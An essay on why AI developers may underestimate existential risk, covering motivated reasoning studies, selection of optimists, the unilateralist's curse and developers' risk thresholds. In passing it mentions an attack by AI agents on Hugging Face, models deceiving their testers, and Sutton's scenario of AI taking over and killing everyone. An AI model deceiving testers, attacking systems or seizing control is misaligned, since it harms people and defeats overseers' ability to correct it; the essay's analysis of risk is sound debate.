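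Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether people judge technologies by how they feel about them. They argued that more useful technologies should, if anything, be riskier, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, including pesticides, surfing and nuclear power.

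The students tended to rate an item's benefits as high when they rated its risks as low. The average correlation between a student's two sets of ratings was −0.33 for those with unlimited time and −0.45 for those with about five seconds per item. A stronger negative correlation under time pressure would be expected if people in a hurry rely on their feelings, but the difference between the groups was only borderline significant.

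In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short passage about each. When the passage described nuclear power's good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. The average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention any benefits. But across the whole experiment, the passages changed the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases and the opposite way in 23 percent.

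Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and mostly replicated its results. People who read about a technology's benefits then rated its risk about 0.6 points lower, which is the result most relevant to the claim about developers. But people who read that a technology had few benefits did not rate it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither study showed that feelings cause the link between perceived benefit and perceived risk. Participants might instead have reasoned that governments would not allow such a useful technology to be very dangerous.

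Motivated reasoning could lead people who spend their working lives on the benefits of AI to underestimate its risks, but not all of them fit this pattern. Amodei expects enormous benefits and has still put the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. He might give a higher figure if he liked AI less, but his enthusiasm has not stopped him from seeing a large risk.

Accidents leave more room for interpretation than short passages do. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) gave supporters and opponents of a technology identical accounts of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on how the safeguards had worked, while opponents focused on the breakdown having happened at all. Both sides tended to become more confident in their existing views. People can interpret the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in the same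 two ways, by pointing either to the companies' restraint afterwards or to the fact that the attack happened.

### Motive or prior belief

Plous's supporters may have started with good reasons to believe their technology was safe, so none of this shows that they wanted it to be safe. Psychologists raised the same objection to all research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s, arguing that people in every supposed case could have been sensibly relying on what they already believed.

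The objection is strong because a reasonable person should be more suspicious of a surprising study. Suppose that 70 percent of studies on alignment are sound and reach the correct conclusion, while the other 30 percent are flawed and equally likely to reach either conclusion. A new study concludes that alignment is unmanageable. An optimist who was 90 percent sure that alignment is manageable should now think there is a 68 percent chance that the study is flawed. A pessimist who thought there was a 10 percent chance that alignment is manageable should put the chance of a flaw at 19 percent. An observer who saw the optimist attack the study's methods and the pessimist defend them might accuse both of bias, even though both had followed Bayes' rule.

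The optimist should still change his mind somewhat. In this example, his confidence that alignment is manageable falls from 90 to 61 percent. If he became more confident after reading the study, that would be harder to explain by his prior belief, but still possible, because he might also have prior beliefs about who carries out such studies and why. Outsiders therefore learn little about developers' motives from watching them argue about a new paper.

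Experiments can separate the effect of people's interests from that of their prior beliefs by assigning the interests at random. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments they ran with co-authors. Participants were randomly assigned to act as the plaintiff or the defendant in the same legal dispute, and they read the case file and tried to negotiate a settlement. The two groups had the same prior beliefs on average, but they still formed self-serving views of what was fair. About 28 percent of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with about 6 percent when they learned them afterwards, which suggests that the roles affected how people evaluated the information as they read.

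Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias among real negotiators. The review covers the group's own work, so its consistent results are not independent replications. Because the people studied stood to gain from a bargain, the review supports Yampolskiy's complaint about careers and stock options better than it supports the claim about childhood fascination, which experimenters cannot randomly assign.

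Many economists instead gave people partly reliable good or bad news, for example about their own abilities, and measured whether people responded more to the good news. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) lists three studies that found this asymmetry and five that did not. One difficulty is that people respond too weakly to information of any kind, which can hide a smaller effect of motive.

Thaler's own experiment avoids this by giving people news from which they should learn nothing. He recruited about 1,000 Americans online and asked them questions with numerical answers on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. For each question, participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always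 wrong, and participants estimated the chance that the source was truthful.

A participant who has just said that the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower than her estimate has no reason to find either message more believable. This holds whatever her politics are and however she reached her estimate, because the question is built around her prior belief. If she trusts "higher" more than "lower", something other than that belief is influencing her.

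Thaler found that people thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that did not. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics fell between these two levels. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true ones that corrected them. A year later, Thaler repeated the experiment with new participants and a preregistered analysis plan, and the main results held.

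He describes the effect with a version of Bayes' rule that has an extra term:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φm

Here m is how much more attractive a person finds one answer than the other, and φ is how susceptible the person is to that attraction. If φ is zero, the person follows Bayes' rule. An uninformative message has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so any change in belief must come from the motive. The square-root rule in the earlier example would produce no change, because the square root of 1 is 1. Thaler's participants acted as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for the answer they liked, which goes beyond discounting unwelcome evidence.

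A single message had a modest effect. For judgements near 50 percent, a gap of 9 points amounts to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 1.2. One shift of that size would lower a 10 percent risk estimate to about 8.5 percent, and ten shifts in the same direction would lower it to below 2 percent if nothing corrected them. These figures are only a rough guide, because a developer's attachment to AGI could be much weaker or stronger than an American's attachment to a political party.

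### From the laboratory to AI developers

None of these experiments tested AI developers, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. The participants were mostly students and online survey respondents, judging matters they had not spent their careers on.

Developers' expertise may not protect them from motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, writes that motives can affect deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence by whether they like its conclusion. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a paper on how people judge news, reports that more complex topics produce more motivated reasoning and that higher cognitive ability sometimes strengthens it. Existential risk from AI is very complex and developers are clever, so on this evidence they could be more prone to the bias than most people.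 But the paper also found that cognitive ability generally improved people's judgement of news, including news that contradicted their own positions.

In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Critch listed biases that he thought would impair judgements of AI risk. He wrote the list for a research agenda on existential safety but left it out after a prospective co-author objected that AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. Many famous results in psychology had failed to replicate by then, so he chose biases that he thought had held up well.

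One relevant bias is the illusion of control, an unjustifiably high expectation of personal success. It could affect how rigorously developers check their belief that they will be able to shut a system down. Another is escalation of commitment, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Software teams seem especially prone to this. A team with a powerful model that is hard to align might keep patching it when it should start again with a safer design.

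Critch also included the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to grow fond of things they encounter often, which a review of 208 experiments found to be robust. Someone who has spent most of his waking hours with computers since the age of eight could have grown fond of them this way. If fondness makes a technology seem safer, as Finucane and colleagues proposed, childhood fascination could lower his risk estimate even if he has no preference about the answer. This is plausible, but it combines two effects that different researchers found in different people, and it may not hold for AI developers.

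Yampolskiy also named optimism bias, the belief that misfortune is less likely to strike oneself than one's peers. It applies less neatly to extinction, which would kill a developer and his peers alike, so he can't consider himself safer from it than they are. But he could believe that his own company's systems are safer than its competitors'. If every company believes this, most of them are probably wrong, and each has a reason to keep developing AGI so that a more careless company doesn't build it first.

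The remaining item, scope insensitivity, is a failure to respond in proportion to very large differences in size. A person may feel much the same about a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everybody. Critch notes that scope insensitivity could lead people to overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it. He focused on underestimates because AI researchers were well funded and generally optimistic, and he did not think exaggerated fears were holding the field back. Someone worried about exaggeration could write a different list, perhaps starting with how easily people can picture a robot uprising from films.

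Critch's list does not include motivated reasoning, and the biases it does include can affect people who have no preference about the answer. So if developers do underestimate the risk, their longing for AGI may contribute little to that error.

Thaler's method could help settle this. Researchers could ask developers to guess how often a particular model tried to deceive its testers in an unpublished experiment, tell them that the true figure is higher or lower, and ask whether they trust the source. A developer who found "lower" more believable than "higher" would show a motive, whatever he believed about the model beforehand. The researchers could then check whether this motive is stronger in developers who have loved the idea of AGI since childhood. They could not run the test on p(doom), because nobody knows the true figure.

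## Selection of optimists into AI development

Developers as a group could underestimate existential risk even if no motive biased any individual developer's judgement. People who think that AGI is feasible, near and safe are more likely than others to work on it, to found companies that build it, and to stay when worried colleagues leave. This selection effect, a skew in a group's opinions caused by who joins or stays, could make developers more hopeful on average than equally informed outsiders, even if none of them had reasoned badly.

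According to *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, what people expect of AI depends partly on what they know about it and partly on other things, such as their general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, and they acquire the knowledge afterwards. AI experts should therefore be more optimistic about AI than a random group of people with the same knowledge would be. This applies only where people rely on personal judgement, because an optimist and a pessimist who follow the same explicit procedure will get the same answer. Estimates of existential risk are almost entirely personal judgement, so selection could skew them considerably.

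Departures can have the same effect. A company might have 100 researchers, half of whom put the risk at 5 percent and half at 30 percent, for an average of 17.5 percent. If 5 of the hopeful researchers and 25 of the worried ones resign over a few years, the average among those who remain falls to about 14 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

People also select among their own plans. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) showed that rational people who start from different beliefs tend to overestimate their chances of success, because they choose the action that looks best to them. Suppose a researcher must choose between two methods of aligning an AI system. Each has a 50 percent chance of working, and she is equally likely to judge that chance as 40 or 60 percent, so she is right on average. But she will pick a method that she rates at 60 percent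 three times out of four, so her estimate for the method she picks will average 55 percent. A rival who picks the other method will be overconfident for the same reason, and each may expect to do better than the other. Van den Steen found that such people also overestimate their control over the outcome. Even without any of the biases on Critch's list, every AI company could therefore believe that its own approach to safety is the best.

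### Two groups of researchers, 18 years apart

Some old predictions fit this account. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, commissioned a collection of public predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 65 of the 95 predictions, and published the result as the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Katja Grace, 2015) compared the predictions of researchers who worked specifically on AGI with those of other AI researchers. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. About 85 percent of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher, meaning that they expected human-level AI sooner.

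There were only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others, so 85 percent means 11 people. A colleague of Grace's quickly sorted them using his knowledge of the field and some online searches. The dates are also rough. If someone had said only that human-level AI would exist by 2060, AI Impacts recorded 2060, even if the person expected it in 2020. The predictions were made over more than a decade, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier, which could account for part of the gap.

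Grace offered three explanations for the difference. The first was expertise. Human-level AI might be coming soon, and the people working on it would be the first to notice. The second was selection, since AI researchers who think AGI is feasible are more likely to go into AGI research. She found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap. The third was the planning fallacy, since AGI was these researchers' own project.

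If AGI researchers know more, other people should move their own estimates towards the dates those researchers predict, but if the researchers are a self-selected group or poor planners, other people should discount those dates. The size of the discount should depend on which of these last two explanations is correct.

Grace tried to tell the explanations apart by the shape of the predictions. The planning fallacy might shorten every AGI researcher's forecast by the same fraction, such as half. Selection would make AGI researchers look like the most optimistic part of the wider field. Expertise might narrow the range of predicted dates or leave some dates that no expert predicted. But all three would produce similar curves and roughly fitted the data, so she concluded that she could not infer much this way. The predictors' ages had almost no correlation with how soon they expected AGI, so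 a wish to live to see it was not an obvious fourth explanation.

AI Impacts nevertheless thought selection bias was likely and argued that most of it would be in the smaller group. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers move into AGI, and that on average they expect it 18 years sooner than the 900 who stay. The average for all 1,000 is then 16.2 years later than the average for those who moved, but only 1.8 years earlier than the average for those who stayed. This is a reason to trust the larger group more if selection explains the whole difference between the groups, which the example does not show.

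The optimists may turn out to be right. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were already speaking of AGI's arrival, and if it arrives by about 2033, the AGI researchers of a decade ago will have predicted its timing more accurately than their colleagues. That would be evidence of their expertise, although a group selected for optimism could also be right by luck.

### Optimism about dates and optimism about safety

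Grace's optimists expected AGI soon, but this does not show that they thought the risk was low. An early date by itself raises a risk estimate.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 of several groups, including people who had attended two AGI conferences in Oxford and the hundred most cited living authors in AI. Asked by what year there would be an even chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, the conference-goers gave a median answer of 2040 and the most cited authors 2050. The survey also asked about the long-run effects if such machines existed. The conference-goers gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24 percent, and the most cited authors gave it 8 percent.

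The conference-goers also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome than the most cited authors did, 28 percent compared with 20. They put the chance of either an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome at about 50 percent, while the most cited authors put it at 28 percent. People committed to AGI seem to have been selected for thinking that it mattered, which made them both more hopeful and more fearful.

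These results are weak evidence against the simple view that enthusiasts play down the danger. One of the two conferences was about the impacts and risks of AGI, although just 7 of the 111 participants attended only that one. The 24 percent is a mean, so a few very worried people could have raised it. Only 29 of the hundred most cited authors replied, compared with 65 percent of the conference participants. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* warns that people who dislike speculation may have thought the whole issue was stupid and never sent back the form in earlier surveys of AI researchers, and the same warning applies here.

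### The unilateralist's curse

Selection can also determine whether anyone builds a dangerous technology at all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) starts from the winner's curse in auctions. When every bidder has to estimate what an item is worth, the person who overestimates it most usually wins and pays too much. Similarly, when any one of several groups can take a step that affects everybody, the group most optimistic about the consequences is the one that acts. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done alone. Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two shipped from England in 1859 because he believed a few could do little harm.

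In their model, N groups each estimate the value of a project to the world. Its true value V* is negative, and each group's estimate contains a random error with the cumulative distribution function F. The probability that a particular group wrongly thinks the project worthwhile is:

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The probability that at least one of them does is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the project's harm equals one standard deviation of them, a single group makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time. With four groups, at least one makes it about half the time. No group in the model is selfish or has a biased estimate. Adding groups tends to bring their average estimate closer to the truth while moving the most hopeful estimate further from it.

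The same reasoning works for risk estimates. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a true risk of catastrophe of 20 percent and that ten groups are able to build it. Each makes an unbiased estimate of the risk, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Each will build if its estimate is below 10 percent. This is 1.25 standard deviations below the true risk, so, writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

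p = Φ((10 − 20)/8) = Φ(−1.25) ≈ 0.106

P = 1 − (1 − 0.106)^10 ≈ 0.67

There is a 67 percent chance that at least one of the ten groups builds, although a typical group thinks the risk is twice what it would accept. The estimates of all ten groups average 20 percent, but the estimates of those that build average about 6 percent. A journalist who interviewed only the builders would hear estimates that average less than a third of the true figure, even though every builder answered honestly.

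The 67 percent figure depends heavily on the groups' errors being independent. AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two groups' errors were 0.5, the chance that at least one built would fall to about 42 percent. If all ten made exactly the same error, it would be about 11 percent, the same as for a single group. However, when the groups share an estimate of the risk that is too low, all ten build and none is left to object.

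The example also assumes that every group would accept the same level of risk, that the danger is the same whoever builds, and that no group learns from the others' decisions. Real companies watch each other closely. A company that sees a competitor start building may decide its own restraint is now pointless, which would make the outcome worse than in the example.

### Ways out of the curse

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should be less willing to act alone. Groups could pool their evidence, or they could vote and accept the result even if they disagreed. If they can't communicate, each can require a more favourable estimate before it acts. The ten groups' combined chance of building would fall back to that of one group if each built only if it put the risk below about 1.7 percent.

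A group could also ask what it would mean if it were the only one that wanted to go ahead. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this question to argue that the curse afflicts only people who naively act on their own first impression. In its example, several scientists decide separately whether to publish a dangerous discovery. A scientist's decision matters only if everyone else has kept quiet. But if they all kept quiet because they thought publication was harmful, her own favourable impression is probably wrong. If she therefore resolves never to publish, the others will resolve the same, and she can no longer learn anything from their silence. The post instead proposes that scientists with a favourable impression publish with some small probability. With 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time, and for whom the two kinds of mistake are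 equally bad, that probability is about 15 percent. By the post's formula, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful paper drops from about 99 percent to about 43 percent. That is still a poor result, and the post recommends a majority vote, which would do much better.

AI developers would find it hard to hold a fair vote on whether to go ahead with a risky project. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who have that ability would exclude them. Someone who decided in 2015 that superintelligence was too dangerous to build does not run an AI company today. If the heads of the leading companies agreed that the risk was acceptable, their agreement would be weaker evidence for that view than it seemed.

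In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepted the theory but doubted that it matters much in most of life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch that kind of mistake. Countries exchange their estimates when they negotiate over shared problems such as pollution. Armstrong thought the curse was a concern where society has no such protections, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. He placed future AI in all three categories. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could in principle act as a later trial, but those promises are voluntary.

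Others object that acting alone has often been good for the world. Many advances came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset an excessive pressure to conform in the past. The historical record is also a poor guide to projects that might kill everyone, because humanity survived every project in it.

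### Who founds an AI company

Yudkowsky and Soares apply a similar idea to the founders in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that almost all the people running the leading companies had seen the arguments that superintelligence would be lethal, and that they know this from speaking to many of these people beforehand. They say that people who really understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", and that those who did had found a way to convince themselves that things would be fine.

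Their argument combines selection with motivated reasoning. They say that founders of new companies generally overestimate their chances because people who do so are more likely to try, and that AI founders need not be more reckless than other founders. But the word "convince" implies that the AI founders also talked themselves into their view. The ten-group example shows that this self-persuasion is unnecessary. If enough capable people consider founding an AI company, some will honestly underestimate the danger, and they are the ones who will go ahead.

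Social pressure may also have filtered people. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015, people who said superintelligence would destroy the world and that this was unacceptable got puzzled looks and little sympathy, while those who mentioned the danger cheerfully had an easier time. If investors and recruits preferred cheerfulness, the people who succeeded in building companies would tend to be those who could talk calmly about catastrophe, however likely they thought it was.

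Several founders do not think the risk is small, so selection on low estimates does not fully explain who starts AI companies. Amodei has said 25 percent, Musk has said as much as 20 percent, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" when asked about extinction soon after human-level AI. Founders could have raised their estimates after starting their companies, but Altman wrote shortly before he co-founded OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If these men had held these views when they had to decide, none of them would have built anything under the 10 percent rule in the example, except perhaps Legg, whose range starts at 5 percent.

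The founders may accept more risk. If the ten groups would build at any estimate below 25 percent, each would have a 73 percent chance of building, and the builders' estimates would average about 16 percent. That is not far below the assumed true risk of 20 percent, so selection would explain little. Selection could still explain a lot if the actual risk is much higher than the founders think, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, because even a founder who estimates 25 percent would then be an optimist.

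Yudkowsky and Soares also respond that some founders did not fully believe their own warnings. They suspect that many executives repeated an exciting story without picturing the deaths of people they knew. This is possible, but it makes their claim about founders hard to test. If founders who give low estimates of the risk have deceived themselves and those who give high estimates don't mean them, no estimate could count against the claim.

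Founders might also be selected for believing that the world will be safer if they build AGI than if they leave it to others. A person could think that the overall risk is 25 percent and still found a company because he expects to reduce it. The unilateralist's curse would then apply to estimates of one's own influence, and the people most likely to found companies would be those who most overestimate theirs. Van den Steen's result about people who overestimate their control supports the same conclusion. Nobody could detect this error from founders' estimates of the overall risk, however high those were.

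Fascination with AGI might even weaken the selection of optimists. People who long to see it may join the field almost regardless of how dangerous they think AGI is, as de Garis did, so a company full of them could have a wider range of opinions about the risk than one whose staff joined because they judged the work safe.

### Selection among safety researchers

People who work on AI safety are also self-selected. A person who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to spend a career reducing it, so those who overestimate the danger are more likely to enter the field. A survey of people in AI safety and governance, described in an Astral Codex Ten post, found that they were more concerned on average than the AI researchers in earlier surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) similarly found that safety researchers were much less likely than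 academics and engineers to think catastrophic risks are overstated, though its sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

Field also found that the least concerned participants knew the least about the concepts used in safety research. This finding has the same problem as Grace's, but in the opposite direction. Learning about the risk may make people worry, or worry may make them learn about it, and a one-time survey can't show which came first.

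In the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, one participant granted that perhaps only people who put the risk above 1 percent become safety researchers, but added that selection affects professional forecasters too. A forecaster who became convinced that AI would probably kill everyone might well quit forecasting to work on the problem, which would leave the remaining forecasters less worried as a group. So neither group is a neutral sample for judging the other, and averaging the views of developers and safety researchers would give the right answer only if their selection biases happened to cancel out.

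Many safety researchers also work for the companies that build AI. They have to be worried enough to choose safety work but hopeful enough to think that a company racing to build AGI is a good place to do it. People who think the problem is hopeless, or that the companies are indefensible, are likely to go elsewhere. Hubinger was worried but stayed at Anthropic when his colleague resigned, so a later survey of the company's safety staff would include him but not the colleague.

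## Underestimating a risk and accepting it

A developer who believes AI has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and builds it anyway may have judged the risk correctly and accepted it. Critics who say that fascination blinds developers to the risk often confuse two effects. Fascination could lower a developer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or it could raise the developer's acceptance threshold, the highest probability at which he would still go ahead. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, calls his own threshold a "Faust parameter".

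The threshold depends on what a person thinks there is to gain and to lose. Let p be the risk, B the value of success and L the cost of catastrophe, with B and L both measured against never building AGI. Going ahead looks worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p)B > pL, or p < B/(B + L)

If catastrophe would be three times as bad as success would be good, B is 1, L is 3 and the threshold is 25 percent. If the developer then comes to value success twice as much, the threshold rises to 40 percent, although his opinion of the danger has not changed.

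A developer who would accept a risk of up to 25 percent, and who thinks the risk is 30 percent, should not build AGI. He would build it if his longing for AGI persuaded him that the risk was only 20 percent, or if it doubled the value he placed on success. Outsiders would see the same decision either way, but he would respond differently to evidence. In the first case, someone could stop him by convincing him that the true figure was 30 percent. In the second, he would already accept that figure and would carry on unless it passed his new threshold of 40 percent.

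The risk a person knowingly accepts also reflects their values. If he follows this rule, the unnamed founder in Harris's story, who would take a 20 percent chance of everyone dying for an 80 percent chance of utopia, must value utopia at least a quarter as much as he dreads everyone's death. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times as bad as success is good would accept at most about a 0.1 percent risk of extinction.

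### Whose gains and losses

A developer can apply the rule selfishly. His gains from AGI may include money, fame and the pleasure of seeing it, while nearly all the losses would fall on other people. If B is 2 for him and 1 for everyone else, L is 3 for all, and the risk is 30 percent, he will want to go ahead and they will want him to stop, even if everyone agrees about the facts. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the one-off danger of superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

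Musk's remark about wanting to be alive to see the outcome (Fortune, 2025) shows how a personal benefit could enter the calculation. Taken literally, it means that seeing AGI has some value to him, w, whether it goes well or badly. His threshold would then be (B + w)/(B + L). If w is half of B in the original example, the threshold rises from 25 to 37.5 percent, regardless of his estimate of the risk.

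But wanting to see AGI is no reason to build it if somebody else will. Another of Musk's remarks, from June 2025, gives a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares quote it on the website If Anyone Builds It. Musk said that he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the Terminator films real. Then he realised that it was happening whether he took part or not, and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. On this account, fear slowed him down for years, until he changed his mind about his own influence but not about the danger. His preference for taking part sounds like fascination, though a wish for power or a hope of making AI safer could also explain it.

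### Extinction as succession

Some people think human extinction would be less of a loss if AI took humanity's place. Google co-founder Larry Page fell out with Musk over this. In the account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as a dispute over whether extinction was acceptable. The account is secondhand and doesn't quite support that description, because in it Page talks about merging with machines and never says that extinction would be acceptable.

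Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which AI systems learn from rewards), invited listeners to imagine that AI systems refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone. He then asked whether that would be so bad. He called it "kind of arrogant" to think that the human form should last forever.

In this passage, Sutton treats the outcome as less bad, but he does not play down the danger. If L were half of B instead of three times B, the acceptance threshold would be 67 percent. His moral view could also affect the figures people report, because someone who counts replacement by worthy machines as a success will give a lower p(doom) than someone who expects the same future and calls it doom.

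A person can hold this view for considered moral reasons, such as the belief that species alone should not decide whose life matters, which is a serious position in ethics. But someone who holds it for that reason should want to know whether the machines would have experiences at all, and whether their lives would go well, before he lets them inherit the world. Someone who holds it because he loves the machines may never ask those questions. It would also help to know whether someone held the view before he had a stake in AI. Harris's friend said that AI executives defended digital life when pressed, which sounds more like a justification found afterwards, although the story is second-hand.

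Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Page and Sutton that it would be a tragedy never to build AI that is smarter than people. But they think Page and Sutton wrongly assume, as Yudkowsky did as a teenager, that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. If they are right, Page and Sutton's moral view depends partly on a factual belief, which an attachment to intelligence could distort. Fascination would then both lower developers' estimate of the risk and raise the level of risk they accept.

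### Getting used to the danger

Far more developers would hate to see AI destroy humanity but keep working on it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think many of them have become used to extreme risk. Bridge engineers, they write, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. They contrast this with an interview in which Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and added that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything would go fine. Even 10 percent is ten thousand times the bridge engineers' limit. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who casually discuss such numbers at work stop finding them shocking.

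Anaesthesia offers a precedent. By the 1950s, 1 to 10 patients died per 10,000 uses of anaesthesia, and the rate stayed about the same for more than two decades. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the rate about a hundredfold. Hyman and Silver, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, argue that doctors had enough information before then, having studied the safety of anaesthesia extensively, but that anaesthetists had grown used to a death rate that was excellent by the standards of health care. If so, the anaesthetists knew the risk and accepted too much of it.

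The comparison with bridges is less convincing, because engineers can make a bridge very safe at a reasonable cost and people can usually manage without it in the meantime. Surgeons rightly accept much higher risks when the patient would otherwise die. Whether AGI is more like a bridge or an operation depends on how badly people would fare without it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also blame optimism about a favoured solution, which would lower developers' estimate of the risk without changing how much risk they would accept. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses other engineers' warnings about the site and says there is maybe a 20 percent chance of hitting obstacles. No sensible customer would believe him. They say that the heads of AI companies are similarly attached to some broad idea that is supposed to make alignment easy. One of their historical examples is Linus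 Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in two fields and insisted, against the evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could cure everything from cancer to heart disease. Pauling's case shows that brilliant people can make this error, but to show that a particular company is making it, a critic would have to find the flaw in its plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares's remaining explanation is that some developers agree that AI is dangerous without feeling it. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman quipped that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The two find no grief or horror in the remark and call this a "missing mood", a phrase from the economist Bryan Caplan.

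Hinton has described something similar in himself. In 2023, soon after resigning from Google, he told the New Statesman that he believed his own warnings intellectually but not emotionally, because the prospect of machines taking over was "too awful". For a person in this state, L feels smaller than he would say it is. A developer who says that catastrophe would be three times as bad as success would be good, but feels that the two are equal in size, may act on a threshold of 50 percent when his stated values imply 25 percent. Fascination could widen the gap between what he says and what he feels by making success easier to picture.

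Hinton left his job and began to warn people, so people may act on a belief even when they can't feel it. Someone who doesn't feel the risk may also sincerely doubt it. David Barber, who directs an AI centre at University College London, told the same magazine that he had heard the arguments about runaway intelligence but did not "get a visceral sense of them". His reason for doubting them was that people don't give AI systems the agency they would need to carry out such threats.

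Hinton was calm in earlier years because he gave less weight to losses that would fall on later generations. In 2015 he suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. When the magazine's interviewer asked why this had not alarmed him at the time, he said that things that will happen in his children's lifetime matter much more than things that won't.

### Reasons to build it anyway

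Down To Earth considers the race between companies perhaps the most important of developers' answers to the charge of recklessness. If a rival will build AGI anyway, a developer is choosing between his AGI and the rival's, and the simple threshold no longer determines whether he should build. Suppose a developer with a threshold of 25 percent thinks the risk is 30 percent if he builds and 35 percent if a rival does. With B at 1 and L at 3, the expected value of building is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. If he abstains and the rival builds with probability q, the expected value is q(0.65 − 1.05) = −0.4q. He should therefore build if q is above 50 percent, although he expects a net loss either way.

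This argument assumes that his decision does not make the rival hurry or take less care. If it does, he is partly responsible for the 35 percent. The argument also depends on his belief that he is the more careful builder. An ordinary researcher can reason more cynically. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one at OpenAI who expects the company, or Google, to destroy the world with or without him, so he thinks he might as well enjoy the salary. They think such reasoning explains some of the industry's behaviour but not most of it.

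They are also suspicious of developers who say that China would build AGI first, because people did not say this when OpenAI began. They argue that someone who really thought both outcomes were terrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Amodei's call in September 2026 for coordination with authoritarian states partly answers this, at least in his case, but it can't show what motivated anyone in 2015.

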